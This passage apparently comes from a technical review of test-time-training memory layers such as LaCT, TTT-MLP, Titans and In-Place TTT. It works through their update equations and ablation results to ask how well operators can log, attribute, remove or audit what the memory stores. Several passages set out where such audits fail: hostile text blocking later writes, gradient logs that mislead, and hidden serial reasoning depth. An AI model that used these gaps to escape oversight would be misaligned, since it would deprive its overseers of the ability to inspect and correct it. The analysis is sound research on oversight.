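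The loss is also a poor measure of how much a token writes. In TTT-Linear, the size of a write depends on the prediction error. In LaCT, it doesn't: a token's contribution to the last layer's gradient has size η · ‖v‖ · ‖φ(k)‖, where φ(k) is the output of the hidden layers, and Muon then changes that size. An operator would learn more by recording how far and in which direction the weights moved in each chunk. A sudden jump in the loss relative to the model's usual range might still indicate unusual text, but no published study seems to have tested this.

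The mirror-image models are also relevant to the worry about optimisers whose objectives nobody chose. They have opposite inner objectives but behave identically, so the sign of the loss alone tells an auditor nothing about a model's behaviour. To interpret the loss formula, the auditor also needs the learned matrix that produces the values.

### Turning the inner loop into a sum

Sun and colleagues' proof that TTT can reduce to linear attention covers only a memory that is a single matrix. Liu, Elflein and colleagues extend the argument to memories with hidden layers. They write the memory as f(x) = Wφ(x) and let e stand for the gradient of the inner loss with respect to the output f(k). By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to W is eφ(k)ᵀ, so one step changes the last layer to

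W′ = W − ηeφ(k)ᵀ

The same step also changes the hidden layers from φ to φ′. The output for a query q is then

o = W′φ′(q) = (W + v̂k̂ᵀ) q̂, where k̂ = φ(k), v̂ = −ηe and q̂ = φ′(q)

This is their Theorem 5.1. The write has the same form as in linear attention, with an effective value v̂, an effective key k̂ and an effective query q̂. Theorem 5.2 repeats the step for every token, starting from W₀:

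oₜ = (W₀ + Σᵢ v̂ᵢk̂ᵢᵀ) q̂ₜ

Theorem 5.3 adds momentum, which multiplies each effective value by a factor that grows over later steps. With a constant step size and a momentum factor of ½, a write adds its full amount at the first step, half of it at the next, then a quarter, and so on, so the total approaches twice the original amount.

The algebra in Theorems 5.1 and 5.2 is correct, but it proves less than the title suggests. Any memory that changes by additions ends as its starting state plus the sum of those additions. The theorems therefore also cover DeltaNet, whose effective value is η(v − Sk). In the earlier DeltaNet example, the effective values are the logged writes of 0.5 and 1.25, and subtracting A's write didn't remove A correctly.

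In linear attention, each term depends only on its own token. The terms in Theorem 5.2 have this property only if the inner loss is −f(k)·v, so that the effective value is ηv, and the hidden layers stay frozen, so that φ(k) doesn't change. LaCT meets the first condition but not the second.

A memory with two numbers shows the difference. Let f(x) = w·u·x, where u is the hidden layer, both numbers start at 1, and η = 0.1. If A arrives first, it raises both w and u to 1.1. B then adds 0.1 × 1.1 × 3 = 0.33 to w, which ends at 1.43. Without A, B would have added 0.3 and w would be 1.3, but subtracting A's logged write of 0.1 from 1.43 leaves 1.33. If u were frozen at 1, B would add 0.3 in both cases and the subtraction would be exact. In LaCT, a write depends on writes from earlier chunks but not on others in its own chunk, as with TTT-Linear's mini-batches.

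Liu, Elflein and colleagues largely concede the point in Appendix I. They show that updating the hidden layers creates nested nonlinear functions, so the output cannot be written as a simple weighted sum over the history. They also show that rescaling the weights after each update prevents the memory from being a simple sum. They still call the rescaled version linear attention because the query reads the matrix linearly.

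*ParaTTT* (2026) suggests a stricter test, which is whether the memory at the end of a chunk is an affine function of the memory at the start. This means that the layer multiplies the old memory by one term and adds another, and both terms depend only on the chunk's tokens. Additive and delta-rule layers, including DeltaNet, pass this test. The original LaCT fails it because of its hidden layers and its rescaling.

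The theorems also apply only if the last layer is linear and has no bias (a constant added to the output). The bias condition is minor, since a bias is equivalent to a weight on an input that always equals 1. The linearity condition is more restrictive. It excludes the complete TTT-Linear layer, which normalises its output after multiplying by the matrix. ViTTT multiplies by a gate at the same point, and Liu, Elflein and colleagues derive a separate formula for it. They expect the theorems to cover Titans but did not test this.

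### A mistake with orthogonalisation

The derivation for LaCT has a more serious problem. Muon orthogonalises the momentum buffer, which is a sum of contributions from many tokens. In Appendix E.3, Liu, Elflein and colleagues move the orthogonalisation inside this sum, applying it to each token's contribution separately. That would be valid if orthogonalisation were linear, but it isn't.

Suppose a token with value 3 is followed by one with value −1. Both have key 1, the step size is 1, and the momentum factor is ½. The momentum buffer holds 3 after the first token and 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 after the second. Muon turns both into 1, so the memory rises by 2. The formula in the appendix orthogonalises the tokens separately, which gives 1 and −1, so the predicted change is 0.

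The discrepancy can be much larger in the real layer, which adds up a whole chunk before applying Muon. If a chunk consisted of 2,048 copies of one token, orthogonalising each copy separately would make the write 2,048 times too large. The learned step sizes would also have no effect, since Muon discards the size of its input.

Without the rescaling, the correct formula for the last layer is

W = W₀ + Σ_c O(M_c)

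where O is the orthogonalisation and M_c is the momentum buffer after chunk c, with its sign reversed. The query still reads a single matrix linearly, so the comparison with linear attention isn't empty. But the sum has one term per chunk, and with momentum even that term contains traces of earlier chunks.

### Which simplified versions allow removal

To find out which parts of LaCT matter, Liu, Elflein and colleagues removed its features one after another until they reached plain linear attention. In the table below, each variant includes all the changes above it. The last column follows from the formulas and applies to the language model. It shows what an engineer can remove from one layer's memory by subtracting a logged write, assuming the other tokens' keys and values stay the same.

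| Version | Perplexity | PSNR | Accuracy | Removable by subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original layer | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% | neither chunk nor token |
| Variant 1: update only the last layer | 15.93 | 25.97 | 79.63% | neither |
| Variant 2: no rescaling of weights | 16.31 | 25.93 | 79.63% | neither |
| Variant 3: a single matrix as memory | 16.23 | 25.71 | 79.39% | neither |
| Variant 4: no learned step size per token | 16.12 | 25.70 | 79.39% | neither |
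| Variant 5: no momentum | 15.97 | 25.70 | 79.39% | a whole chunk |
| Variant 6: no orthogonalisation | 16.80 | 25.73 | 79.54% | a chunk or a token |

(Some changes don't apply to the two image tasks, so their figures repeat. ViTTT doesn't use Muon, and its last step removes a simpler normalisation of the gradient.)

The paper's introduction reports that the full TTT model beats plain linear attention by 0.87 in perplexity. That figure is the difference between Variant 6 and Variant 1, the best version in the table. The difference between Variant 6 and the original layer is only 0.37, which the paper elsewhere rounds to 0.4. This is not much larger than the 0.24 difference between the original layer and its gradient-ascent version.

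Removing orthogonalisation causes the largest single change in the language results, raising perplexity by 0.83. Orthogonalisation therefore seems to be the feature that matters most for language, and it also prevents the memory from splitting into one term per token. There is fairly good evidence that a single matrix is enough for the language model, since Variant 5 did better than the original, but weaker evidence that plain linear attention would do equally well.

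Variant 5 is a good compromise for oversight. Its perplexity is only 0.04 above the best version, and an engineer can remove a chunk of 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words, with one subtraction. Removing a single token takes only slightly more work. The engineer subtracts the token's contribution from the chunk's logged sum, orthogonalises the sum again, and replaces the old write with the new one, leaving every other chunk's write unchanged.

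In Variants 1 to 4, the engineer would also have to redo the momentum, the orthogonalisation and any rescaling for all later chunks. The contributions to these calculations stay the same because they don't depend on the memory, unlike in the original layer, where the engineer has to recompute the gradients too. Removing text from a whole model still requires a replay for all versions.

Developers have reason to prefer the simpler versions because they run faster. When a layer's updates no longer depend on the current memory, a GPU can work on many chunks at once. In the paper's measurements, the original layer processed 4.3 million tokens per second and the parallel form of Variant 5 processed 57.3 million. The gain for a whole model is much smaller because the memory layers are only part of the computation. Training with Variant 2 was 1.19 times faster overall.

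### Later evidence

The two image tasks provide little evidence about dependence between writes. *Online Neural Space Time Memory for Dynamic Novel View Synthesis* (2026) notes that the view-synthesis experiments used a single chunk update on static scenes, whereas its own system makes 30 to 60 updates in a row. ViTTT also takes one step per image. With a single update, no write can depend on an earlier one, so the results may not hold for a memory that is updated many times. Only the language-model experiment tested repeated updates, with about 16 chunks in a text of 32,000 tokens.

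Even for language, the evidence on nonlinear memories is mixed. *Test-Time Training Done Right* found that LaCT's network did better than a single matrix on language and view synthesis, although the matrix version had a larger memory. In the table above, replacing the network with a matrix hurt view synthesis but not language. The two papers used different training data and measures, and Liu, Elflein and colleagues had frozen the hidden layers before they made this change. These differences may explain the disagreement.

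*Linearizing Vision Transformer with Test-Time Training*, presented at the same conference, starts with a pretrained image classifier that uses ordinary attention and has an accuracy of 72.05%. The paper replaces the attention with other layers while keeping the pretrained weights. With those weights frozen and only the new parts trained, plain linear attention reached 3.71% accuracy, while nonlinear memories with two or three layers, or with the same kind of network as LaCT, reached between 65.98% and 67.33%.

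The 3.71% result overstates the difference because plain linear attention had no new parts to train. With extra learned projections for its queries and keys, it reached 24.39%, compared with 65.98% for a two-layer memory with about the same number of new parameters. The gap is still large, though some of it may come from the memory's learned starting weights rather than its updates. When the researchers trained all the weights, linear attention with the extra projections reached 66.23% and the two-layer memory reached 68.14%.

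A nonlinear memory and linear attention are therefore not interchangeable. They give similar results when outer training can adapt the rest of the model, as it did in the reduction experiments, but this doesn't show that the two layers compute the same thing. *DeltaTTT* (2026), a later paper on nonlinear memories, describes the work more cautiously than the work's own title does. It cites the finding that a better fit between keys and values need not improve performance, and refers only to "connections" with learned linear attention.

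In *Modular TTT*, Tang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested the parts of gradient-trained memory layers separately in language models of 160 and 410 million parameters. Squared error and the loss −f(k)·v performed about equally well, so developers can probably choose the second, which makes writes easier to separate, without losing much performance. Adding a single nonlinear layer to the memory also helped, but it makes each write depend on the memory's current output again, because the gradient then includes the slope of the nonlinear function at that output. Their best design, trained at up to 1.45 billion parameters, performed about as well as Gated DeltaNet, which still allows exact attribution inside one layer.

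## TTT-MLP and Titans: memory stored in a nonlinear network

A matrix can store only linear relations between keys and values, so its output for the key a + b must be the sum of its outputs for a and b. Sun and colleagues therefore also built TTT-MLP, a layer whose memory is a small two-layer network (a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP). This network multiplies the key by one matrix, applies GELU, a nonlinear function similar to LaCT's SiLU, to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. TTT-MLP uses the same squared-error inner loss, 16-token mini-batches and normalisation as TTT-Linear.

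The hidden layer in TTT-MLP is four times as wide as the key. For a key of length d, the memory therefore holds 8d² numbers, eight times as many as the matrix in TTT-Linear. The base step size is 0.1, compared with 1 in TTT-Linear.

### One write to a two-layer memory

The smallest network of this kind has two numbers, w and u:

f(x) = w · relu(ux)

Relu returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose w and u both start at 1, the step size is 0.1, and the inner loss is ½(f − v)². Token A has key 1 and, this time, value 2. The memory returns 1, so the error is −1. The gradient for w is the error times relu(u), and the gradient for u is the error times w. Both gradients are −1, so both weights move to 1.1 and the memory now returns 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21.

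The output has risen by 0.21. The change in w accounts for 0.1, the change in u for another 0.1, and the product of the two changes for the last 0.01. Tang and colleagues derive the same kind of term for a memory of two matrices with no nonlinear function between them, so the term comes from stacking the layers.

Token B arrives with key 1 and value 3. Its error is 1.21 − 3 = −1.79, which raises each weight by 0.1 × 1.79 × 1.1 ≈ 0.197. Both weights end at 1.297, and the memory returns 1.682. The initial memory accounts for 1 of this. On their own, A's changes would add 0.21 and B's logged changes would add 0.433. The remaining 0.039 exists only because both tokens changed the memory. An investigator can divide it equally between the tokens, as DeltaTrace does, but another rule would be just as valid. Linear attention and DeltaNet need no such rule inside a single layer.

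Removing a token's write is harder too. As in the two-number LaCT example, subtracting A's logged write leaves each weight at 1.197, when it would have been 1.2 without A. Under the delta rule, an engineer can correct for this, because each later token multiplies A's write by a factor that depends only on that token's key and step size. In the network, the factor also depends on what A wrote. B shrinks A's write from 0.1 to 0.097, a factor of 0.97, but if A's value had been 3, A would have written 0.2 and B would have shrunk it to 0.187, a factor of 0.94. The engineer therefore has to rerun B's update and every later one on a memory without A.

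This matters less for a whole model, because stacked layers already force a full replay in every design. The loss of exact attribution matters more. A single replay of a DeltaNet gives every token's exact share of one layer's output, but no equivalent exists for a nonlinear memory.

### Two memories that give the same answers

Suppose a second memory has w = 10 and u = 0.1. It returns the same output as the first memory (w = u = 1) for every key. But when A arrives, w moves to 10.01 and u to 1.1, so it returns 11.01, while the first memory returns 1.21.

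Tang and colleagues show that the same happens with matrices, and consider it one reason why deep memories are hard to optimise. It also limits what an auditor can learn by querying a copy of the memory. When the memory is a matrix, its outputs for all possible keys determine the matrix, and therefore how the next token will change it. A network's outputs don't determine its weights, so the auditor needs the weights themselves to predict how much the next token can change the network. In a real model, every text starts from the same learned weights and the steps are small, so ordinary text probably doesn't produce differences as extreme as this one. Nobody appears to have tested whether hostile text can.

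The safe step size also depends on the memory's current weights. With the delta rule, designers can prevent overshoot by limiting the step size and the length of the keys. But if w and u have both grown to 5, the memory returns 25 for a key of 1, and a token with key 1 and value 25.1 moves that output to 25.50. The same step of 0.1 that worked well at the start has turned an error of 0.1 into an error of 0.4 in the other direction. This may be why TTT-MLP has a smaller base step than TTT-Linear.

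A single token can also block later writes. If the first token has value −10, it moves both weights from 1 to −0.1. The relu then returns zero for every positive key, so both gradients are zero and no later token with a positive key can change the memory. GELU has a softer cutoff, and a real memory has hundreds of hidden units, so one token is unlikely to block them all. But an overseer who finds that a passage barely changed the memory can't conclude that its content was familiar.

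### Momentum and forgetting in Titans

The best-known memory of this type comes from Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, a paper from Google Research. It keeps the squared-error inner loss and adds two terms to the update. With W for the memory and M for a momentum buffer, the equations are

Mₜ = μₜMₜ₋₁ − ηₜ∇ℓ(Wₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Wₜ = (1 − αₜ)Wₜ₋₁ + Mₜ

(The paper writes θ for the step size and η for the momentum factor.) Three gates control the update:

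| Gate | Low value | High value |
|---|---|---|
| Step size ηₜ | the layer mostly ignores the current token's gradient | the gradient has a large effect |
| Momentum factor μₜ | the layer drops the gradients of earlier tokens | it carries them forward |
| Forgetting gate αₜ | the layer keeps its old memory | it erases the old memory |

Each gate is a function of the current token. *Decision Titan* (2026), which uses the design in reinforcement learning, notes that the model learns the gates for momentum and forgetting during outer training. The loss and the rules for the gates therefore stay fixed in deployment, as in TTT-Linear but unlike in the later self-modifying versions of Titans.

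Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient "surprise", because people remember events that violate their expectations. They call the current token's gradient "momentary surprise" and the buffer's contents "past surprise". They add momentum because the gradient can become very small after several surprising tokens, so the layer might miss important information that follows.

In the equations, the momentum buffer holds gradients from earlier tokens, so momentum repeats earlier writes rather than strengthening the next token's write. With μ = 0.9, a token's write is still repeated at 59% of its original strength five tokens later. An operator who logs only the total change to the memory at each token could therefore attribute a write to a harmless word when it came from the sentence before.

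Momentum also complicates forgetting. Behrouz and colleagues write that setting α to 1 clears the entire memory, but the second equation then leaves Wₜ = Mₜ. Suppose a token writes 1 to a memory that holds a single number, the next token sets α to 1, μ stays at 0.9, and every gradient after the first token is zero. The memory still holds 0.9 after the clearing, and with no more forgetting it climbs towards 9 as the momentum buffer empties. In practice, later gradients would usually correct some of this. To erase the earlier token completely, the layer has to set μ to 0 when it sets α to 1.

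The reset test has a similar problem. If an operator restored the weights between texts but not the momentum buffer, part of one user's text could enter the next user's memory.

In a network with several layers, strong forgetting can also leave the memory barely able to record what comes next. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so if the forgetting gate shrinks w and u from 1 to 0.1, token A moves the output by only 0.004, compared with 0.21 before. *ParaTTT* avoids this by shrinking only the changes made since the start of the text, so that forgetting returns the memory to its learned starting point. The Titans paper leaves out details such as normalisation, which may also reduce the problem.

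### When the memory influences what it stores

Behrouz and colleagues combine the memory with attention in three ways. In Memory as a Context (MAC), the model splits the text into segments. It looks up each segment in the memory and gives the result to an attention layer along with the segment. It then writes the attention layer's output to the memory. In Memory as a Gate (MAG), the memory and the attention layer process the same input side by side, and a gate combines their outputs. In Memory as a Layer (MAL), attention processes the memory's output.

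MAC is the hardest to investigate. In the layers discussed so far, the keys and values don't depend on that layer's own memory, so an engineer who has logged them can rerun one layer on its own. In MAC, the memory's output for a segment affects the keys and values it stores from that segment. Removing a token can therefore change everything the same layer writes afterwards, even in the model's lowest layer, so the engineer has to rerun the attention as well.

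MAG has no such loop, but whether it performs worse than MAC depends on the task. In the paper's component tests, MAG had a lower perplexity than MAC (25.70 against 26.67) but did slightly worse on long documents (96.70% against 97.95%). The gap was wider on the hardest retrieval test with 16,000 tokens, where MAG scored 88.2% and MAC scored 95.2%.

### What a large gradient tells an overseer

Sun and colleagues write that their memory "remembers inputs that produce large gradients". An operator can log the gradients, just as they can log the errors in TTT-Linear, to record which inputs the layer wrote strongly into its memory.

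The record can be compact because, as the equations in *ParaTTT* show, each token's gradient for a matrix is the product of two vectors: the input to that matrix and the error signal at its output. For a TTT-MLP memory with keys of length 64, storing these vectors takes 640 numbers per token, while a full copy of the two matrices takes 32,768. An investigator who also has the step sizes, and the other gates for Titans, can rebuild the memory at any token by adding up the logged writes. As with TTT-Linear, this log isn't enough to work out what the memory would hold without a given token.

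Like a large error in TTT-Linear, a large gradient means the memory predicted a value badly, not that the token is important or dangerous. If the memory already returns 2 for key 1, another token with key 1 and value 2 writes nothing, whether it repeats a greeting or confirms a bank transfer.

In a network, the size of the error does not determine the size of the gradient. Token A causes an error of 1 in both memories that give the same answers, but the combined gradient has length 1.4 in one and 10 in the other. In the memory with the blocked relu, the gradient can be zero even when the error is large. Gradient sizes from early and late in a text may therefore not be comparable, so an operator should also log the error and the actual change in the weights.

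### Whether depth improves performance

Storing memory in a network instead of a matrix may make it harder to oversee, and in the original comparison the network helped mainly on long texts. Sun and colleagues found that TTT-MLP had lower perplexity than TTT-Linear at every model size on 2,000-token texts, but its extra computation cancelled out the advantage. With equal computation, TTT-MLP did worse on short texts and better on long ones.

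They attribute this to the network's larger capacity, which is useful only when there is enough text to fill it. But TTT-MLP's memory is also eight times as large, and a larger matrix can store more associations too, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of nonlinearity from the effect of size. *Mela* (2026), which describes another design with a neural memory, also notes that what such a memory can represent depends on both its capacity and its architecture.

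For Titans, Behrouz and colleagues changed one component of the memory module at a time:

| Version | Perplexity | Reasoning accuracy | Long-document accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete memory module | 27.01 | 47.83% | 92.68% |
| Linear memory | 28.49 | 46.97% | 85.34% |
| No momentum | 28.98 | 45.49% | 87.12% |
| No forgetting | 29.04 | 45.11% | 85.60% |

Forgetting and momentum mattered more than depth for perplexity and reasoning. On long documents, replacing the network with a linear memory hurt performance the most, though only slightly more than removing the forgetting gate. In a separate test with one to four layers, each additional layer improved perplexity at every text length but slowed training. Extra layers usually add parameters to the memory, so this test has the same weakness as the comparison between TTT-MLP and TTT-Linear.

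Later studies disagree about depth. Tang and colleagues got a validation loss of 3.038 with a single matrix and 3.124 with two matrices and a nonlinear function between them (lower is better). None of their deeper memories beat the single matrix, and two versions with normalisation failed to train. LaCT's language model also performed no worse when researchers reduced its network to a matrix.

*ParaTTT* reports the opposite result. In models with 340 million parameters, its two-layer memory had a perplexity of 25.46 on Wikipedia text, against 26.57 for Gated DeltaNet. On one test of finding facts in web pages, it scored 41.9% and Gated DeltaNet scored 32.5%. The advantage was smaller at 1.3 billion parameters. These figures come from single training runs, and the researchers didn't match the layers for computation or memory size. They also reran TTT-MLP at 340 million parameters, where it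 did slightly better than Gated DeltaNet on Wikipedia text (26.12) but much worse on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

The way these layers group tokens may explain part of the disagreement. Tang and colleagues computed all the gradients in a 256-token chunk from the same memory, whereas *ParaTTT* approximates an update after every token. Depth may help mainly when each write depends on the writes just before it, and this dependence also makes removal difficult. The two studies differ in many other ways, so this is only a possibility.

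One result in *ParaTTT* suggests a compromise. A variant whose last layer starts at zero still performed well when its hidden layer was not updated. The memory is then a fixed nonlinear function of the key, followed by a matrix that Gated DeltaNet updates. Since only the matrix changes, an investigator can again calculate every token's exact share of the layer's output. With the hidden updates on, the variant reached a perplexity of 26.06, roughly midway between Gated DeltaNet and the main model, but those updates seem to have contributed little to that result.

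Speed has been another obstacle. *ParaTTT* guesses the hidden layers' gradients for the whole text, then refines the guess in rounds that each process many tokens in parallel. Its models train 4.9 times as fast as TTT-MLP but only about a third as fast as linear layers. Replaying a whole conversation as one prompt is riskier with this method. In TTT-Linear, doing so changes only the rounding, but *ParaTTT* uses two approximate rounds to process a prompt and exact updates to generate text, so the replay differs more from the original run. The replay has to process the prompt and the generated text separately, as the original run did.

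### Independent tests of Titans

Google's paper came without code and left several design choices open. In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) built a small version, mostly following the MAC design. Adding the memory consistently improved results. On a film recommendation task, a score for how highly the model ranked the correct film rose from 0.34 with attention alone to 0.44 with memory. But a standard model without such a memory scored 0.45, and Di Nepi and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to splitting the input into short chunks.

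They also tested whether a trained model could keep learning by updating only its memory. They froze the rest of the model and trained the memory's weights on news articles, using the inner loss. After 50 passes, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and further training slowly made it worse. They conclude that memory updates alone are not enough for meaningful test-time learning. One explanation they suggest is that the frozen projections, which produce the keys and values, no longer suit the memory as it changes.

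This is mildly reassuring for an overseer who worries that a saved memory could gradually acquire new abilities. But the model was very weak, predicting only about 5% of hidden words correctly. The experiment also measured average accuracy over many articles, which could stay the same even if the memory had stored one harmful instruction. The result is weak evidence about ordinary use, where the memory has to recall something from earlier in the same text.

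Evidence from other fields is mixed. *On Memory* (2025) compared memory designs in world models, which predict how an environment will change. Titans showed no visible benefit over short periods but was competitive on some measures over the longest period tested.

### Reading a nonlinear memory

No published study seems to have decoded the contents of a TTT-MLP or Titans memory in a language model, as researchers have done for Mamba. The nearest evidence comes from *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), which trained a small Titans model on sets of 10, 25 and 50 facts. Judging by its training loss, the model memorised all of them. Depending on the number of facts, however, it completed only 0 to 40% correctly when it had to produce the answer, and 45 to 85% when it could choose from a list. The test was tiny, and the paper promotes a rival system that stores facts as separate records. The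 gap still matters for audits, because a model may have stored a fact even if it can't answer a question about it.

*AI Engram* (2026) tries to isolate, layer by layer, the weight changes that a particular experience caused in a deep network. If it identifies those changes correctly, subtracting them from the trained weights should restore the network's earlier response to that experience, and adding them to the original weights should produce the later response. An investigator could in principle run both checks on a TTT memory, but nobody appears to have tried.

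A nonlinear memory also affects how much hidden reasoning a model can do. Sheffield and colleagues rated DeltaNet as only a moderate increase in opaque serial depth because an equivalent computation needs far fewer sequential steps. No such exact shortcut is known for TTT-MLP, which has to finish each mini-batch before it starts the next, so a text of 100,000 tokens requires 6,250 updates in a row. Behrouz and colleagues state a theorem that Titans, unlike transformers and DeltaNet, can solve problems outside TC⁰, which is roughly the class of problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve. One candidate for such a problem is working out the final order of a set of objects after a long series of swaps.

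*ParaTTT* offers some evidence about how much of this depth trained models use. On texts of 512 tokens, a few rounds of parallel refinement gave nearly the same next-word predictions as the exact sequence of updates. Those models apparently didn't depend on long chains of hidden steps, although outer training with only a few rounds would have discouraged this. On longer documents the predictions differed more, and additional rounds removed only part of the difference.

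## TTT-E2E and In-Place TTT: updating the model's own MLP weights

TTT-MLP and Titans store the text in an added memory component. A standard transformer already has an MLP after each attention layer. These MLPs hold much of the model's general knowledge, learned in outer training, and their weights normally stay fixed in deployment. TTT-E2E, In-Place TTT and TTT-NTP use some of these weights as the memory, so storing a document changes weights that the model also relies on for everything else.

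### How TTT-E2E trains on the text

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, start with a transformer whose attention covers only the most recent 8,000 tokens. To carry older text forward, the model continues its ordinary training on that text. It predicts each token from the ones before it, compares the prediction with the token that actually came next, and takes gradient steps on the inner loss

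ℓₜ(W) = −log p(xₜ; W)

where p(xₜ; W) is the probability that the model with weights W gave to the actual token xₜ. If that probability was 1/4, the loss is 1.39. If an update raises it to 1/2, the loss falls to 0.69. Developers use the same loss to train nearly all language models, and it involves no learned keys or values.

The inner loop changes only the MLPs in the last quarter of the model's blocks, where a block is an attention layer and the MLP that follows it. In a model with 760 million parameters, it updates 88 million parameters across 6 of the 24 blocks. Updating one or three blocks wasn't enough for long texts, and updating twelve worked about as well as six. The attention layers stay frozen because changing them in the inner loop made outer training unstable. Each updated block also has a second MLP that never changes, which Tandon and colleagues added as "safe" storage for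 knowledge from pretraining.

The model takes one step for every 1,000 tokens. Tandon and colleagues warn that steps based on a single token can easily make the gradients explode by chance. One strange token can produce a huge gradient and move the weights to a point where the next gradient is larger still. Under the delta rule, designers can prevent this by limiting the step size and key length, but no such simple limit exists for a loss that passes through several blocks. Averaging over 1,000 tokens reduces the risk, since one gradient of size 1,000 among 999 of size 1 gives an average of at most about 2. Averaging protects less against a hostile passage long enough to fill a whole batch.

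As in LaCT, window attention covers the text that the weights haven't yet been updated on, so the window has to be at least as long as a batch.

Outer training prepares the starting weights W₀ for these updates. Ordinary training looks for weights that predict well if they never change. TTT-E2E instead runs the inner loop on every training text and minimises the average of

ℓₜ(Wᵢ₋₁)

where Wᵢ₋₁ are the weights after all the batches before the one that contains token t. As in TTT-Linear, outer training has to work back through every inner update, which means taking gradients of gradients. In a toy model without attention, updating weights from ordinary training barely helped, while weights trained for updating did almost as well as full attention. The extra calculation made training on 8,000-token texts 3.4 times slower than training a transformer with full attention.

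TTT-E2E also predicted the first 1,000 tokens of a text better than full attention did, before it had made any update. Tandon and colleagues suggest that its starting weights only have to suit the current batch, since updates will produce new weights for later text. If so, an evaluator who uses prompts of a few hundred tokens tests only W₀, which outer training tuned for the start of a text. Evaluators would need to use long prompts and keep the inner loop running, because the model was never trained to work with it off.

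### What the updated weights retain

The largest TTT-E2E model had 3 billion parameters and was tested on texts of up to 128,000 tokens. As the texts grew longer, its prediction loss stayed below full attention's by about the same margin, while Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet fell behind. It also processed a 128,000-token prompt 2.7 times as fast as full attention.

It was much worse at finding a specific fact. The table shows how often each model retrieved a number hidden in a long text. The second column gives the share of the text that fits in an 8,000-token window.

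| Text length | Share in window | Window attention alone | TTT-E2E | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 50% | 43% | 43% | 100% |
| 32,000 | 25% | 28% | 28% | 100% |
| 64,000 | 12.5% | 16% | 16% | 100% |
| 128,000 | 6.25% | 5% | 5% | 86% |

TTT-E2E did no better than the same kind of model without updates, and both scores are close to the fraction of the text that fits in the attention window. The simplest explanation is that the model found the number only when it was still in that window. The updates improved prediction overall, perhaps by recording the text's topic and style, but didn't preserve the number.

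An investigator who asks such a model what it read 50,000 tokens ago may therefore learn very little, even though that passage has changed how the model writes. However, the test uses a number unrelated to the surrounding text, and compression tends to drop such details. Repeated or relevant content may survive better.

### In-Place TTT writes a plain sum into one matrix

TTT-E2E models need expensive special training. Feng and colleagues, who presented In-Place TTT as an oral paper at ICLR 2026, wanted a method that developers could add to an existing model. The MLPs in most current models have the same form as LaCT's memory, W [SiLU(U₁h) ∘ (U₂h)]. In-Place TTT freezes U₁ and U₂ and updates only W, in every sixth layer. The key is the vector in square brackets, called z here, and the inner loss is −(Wz)·v. One gradient step therefore adds ηvzᵀ, and the matrix that the layer uses for a new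 chunk of text is

W = W₀ + η Σⱼ vⱼzⱼᵀ

where W₀ is the pretrained matrix and the sum runs over all tokens in earlier chunks.

The write doesn't depend on what W already contains, so within one layer an engineer can attribute and remove each token's contribution exactly, as in linear attention. The layer's output for a new z separates into W₀z, which comes from outer training, and one term η(zⱼ·z)vⱼ for each earlier token. An overseer can therefore measure how much of the output comes from the text, even though both contributions are stored in the same matrix. Removing a token's effect from the whole model still requires a replay.

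Feng and colleagues argue that the value v should represent the next token instead of the current one. Suppose a text contains "code 4417" and later repeats the word "code". If the layer stored the vector for "4417" under the key for "code", its output now shifts towards "4417", the correct prediction. Storing the vector for "code" would instead shift the output towards the word the model has just read. Feng and colleagues prove a version of this for a single block, assuming that the vectors of different tokens are nearly perpendicular.

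In the working version, the target is a learned mix of vectors from nearby positions, multiplied by a learned matrix. Outer training therefore determines what the layer stores, as it does in TTT-Linear.

The In-Place TTT paper tests the method by training Qwen3-4B-Base on about 35 billion more tokens, with and without In-Place TTT. On RULER, a set of retrieval and tracking tasks, the updates raised the score from 74.3 to 78.7 at 64,000 tokens, from 74.8 to 77.0 at 128,000, and from 41.7 to 43.9 at 256,000, which is twice the longest training length. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B gained 2.1 and 2.7 points at 64,000 tokens.

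The total update is a plain sum, so it can keep growing as the text gets longer. In the Qwen3-4B tests, the researchers therefore scaled down any chunk's update that exceeded a fixed size. This limits how far one chunk can move the weights, but updates from many chunks can still add up. It also makes removing a single token's contribution slightly harder, because the engineer has to recompute the scaling for that token's chunk.

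### TTT-NTP makes one write before the answer

*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026) updates the same matrix but uses a different target. Each token's target is the hidden vector that enters the same layer's MLP at the next position, multiplied by a learned matrix. In Qwen3-4B, with everything else kept the same, this target scored about 5 to 9 points higher on RULER than the best of three learned mixes of neighbouring positions.

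During outer training, TTT-NTP adds up its writes as In-Place TTT does. When answering a prompt, it works more like MesaNet. The model first processes the whole prompt with its weights unchanged. It then solves a regression over at most the last 8,192 tokens to find the change in W that best maps the keys to their targets, with a penalty on large changes. It scales this change down, adds it to W, generates the answer, and restores the original weights.

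This order lets an overseer generate the answer twice from the same processed prompt, once with the write and once without. Any difference beyond random sampling comes from the write. In TTT-E2E, by contrast, each update affects how the model processes the rest of the prompt, so isolating one update's effect requires rerunning everything after it.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested what happens if the model uses a simple sum at this stage instead of the regression:

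| RULER average | No write | Simple sum | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.8 | 12.6 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.9 | 71.2 | 86.0 |

The paper explains that the sum strengthens the directions that occur most often in the prompt until a few of them dominate the matrix. Both versions used the same prompts and targets, so a badly scaled write could ruin a working model without any hostile text. The final method limits the change to 10% of the matrix's size and rescales each row to its original length.

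On LongBench-v2, which asks multiple-choice questions about real documents, TTT-NTP raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 25.6% to 31.2% and Mistral-7B's from 26.5% to 30.2%. The test had only 215 questions, so these gains amount to 12 and 8 more correct answers. The same extra training, with no weight updates during use, accounted for 8 of Llama's 12 and 2 of Mistral's 8. Both original models also scored close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The RULER results are stronger evidence, with average gains of 2.9 to 4.1 points in four models.

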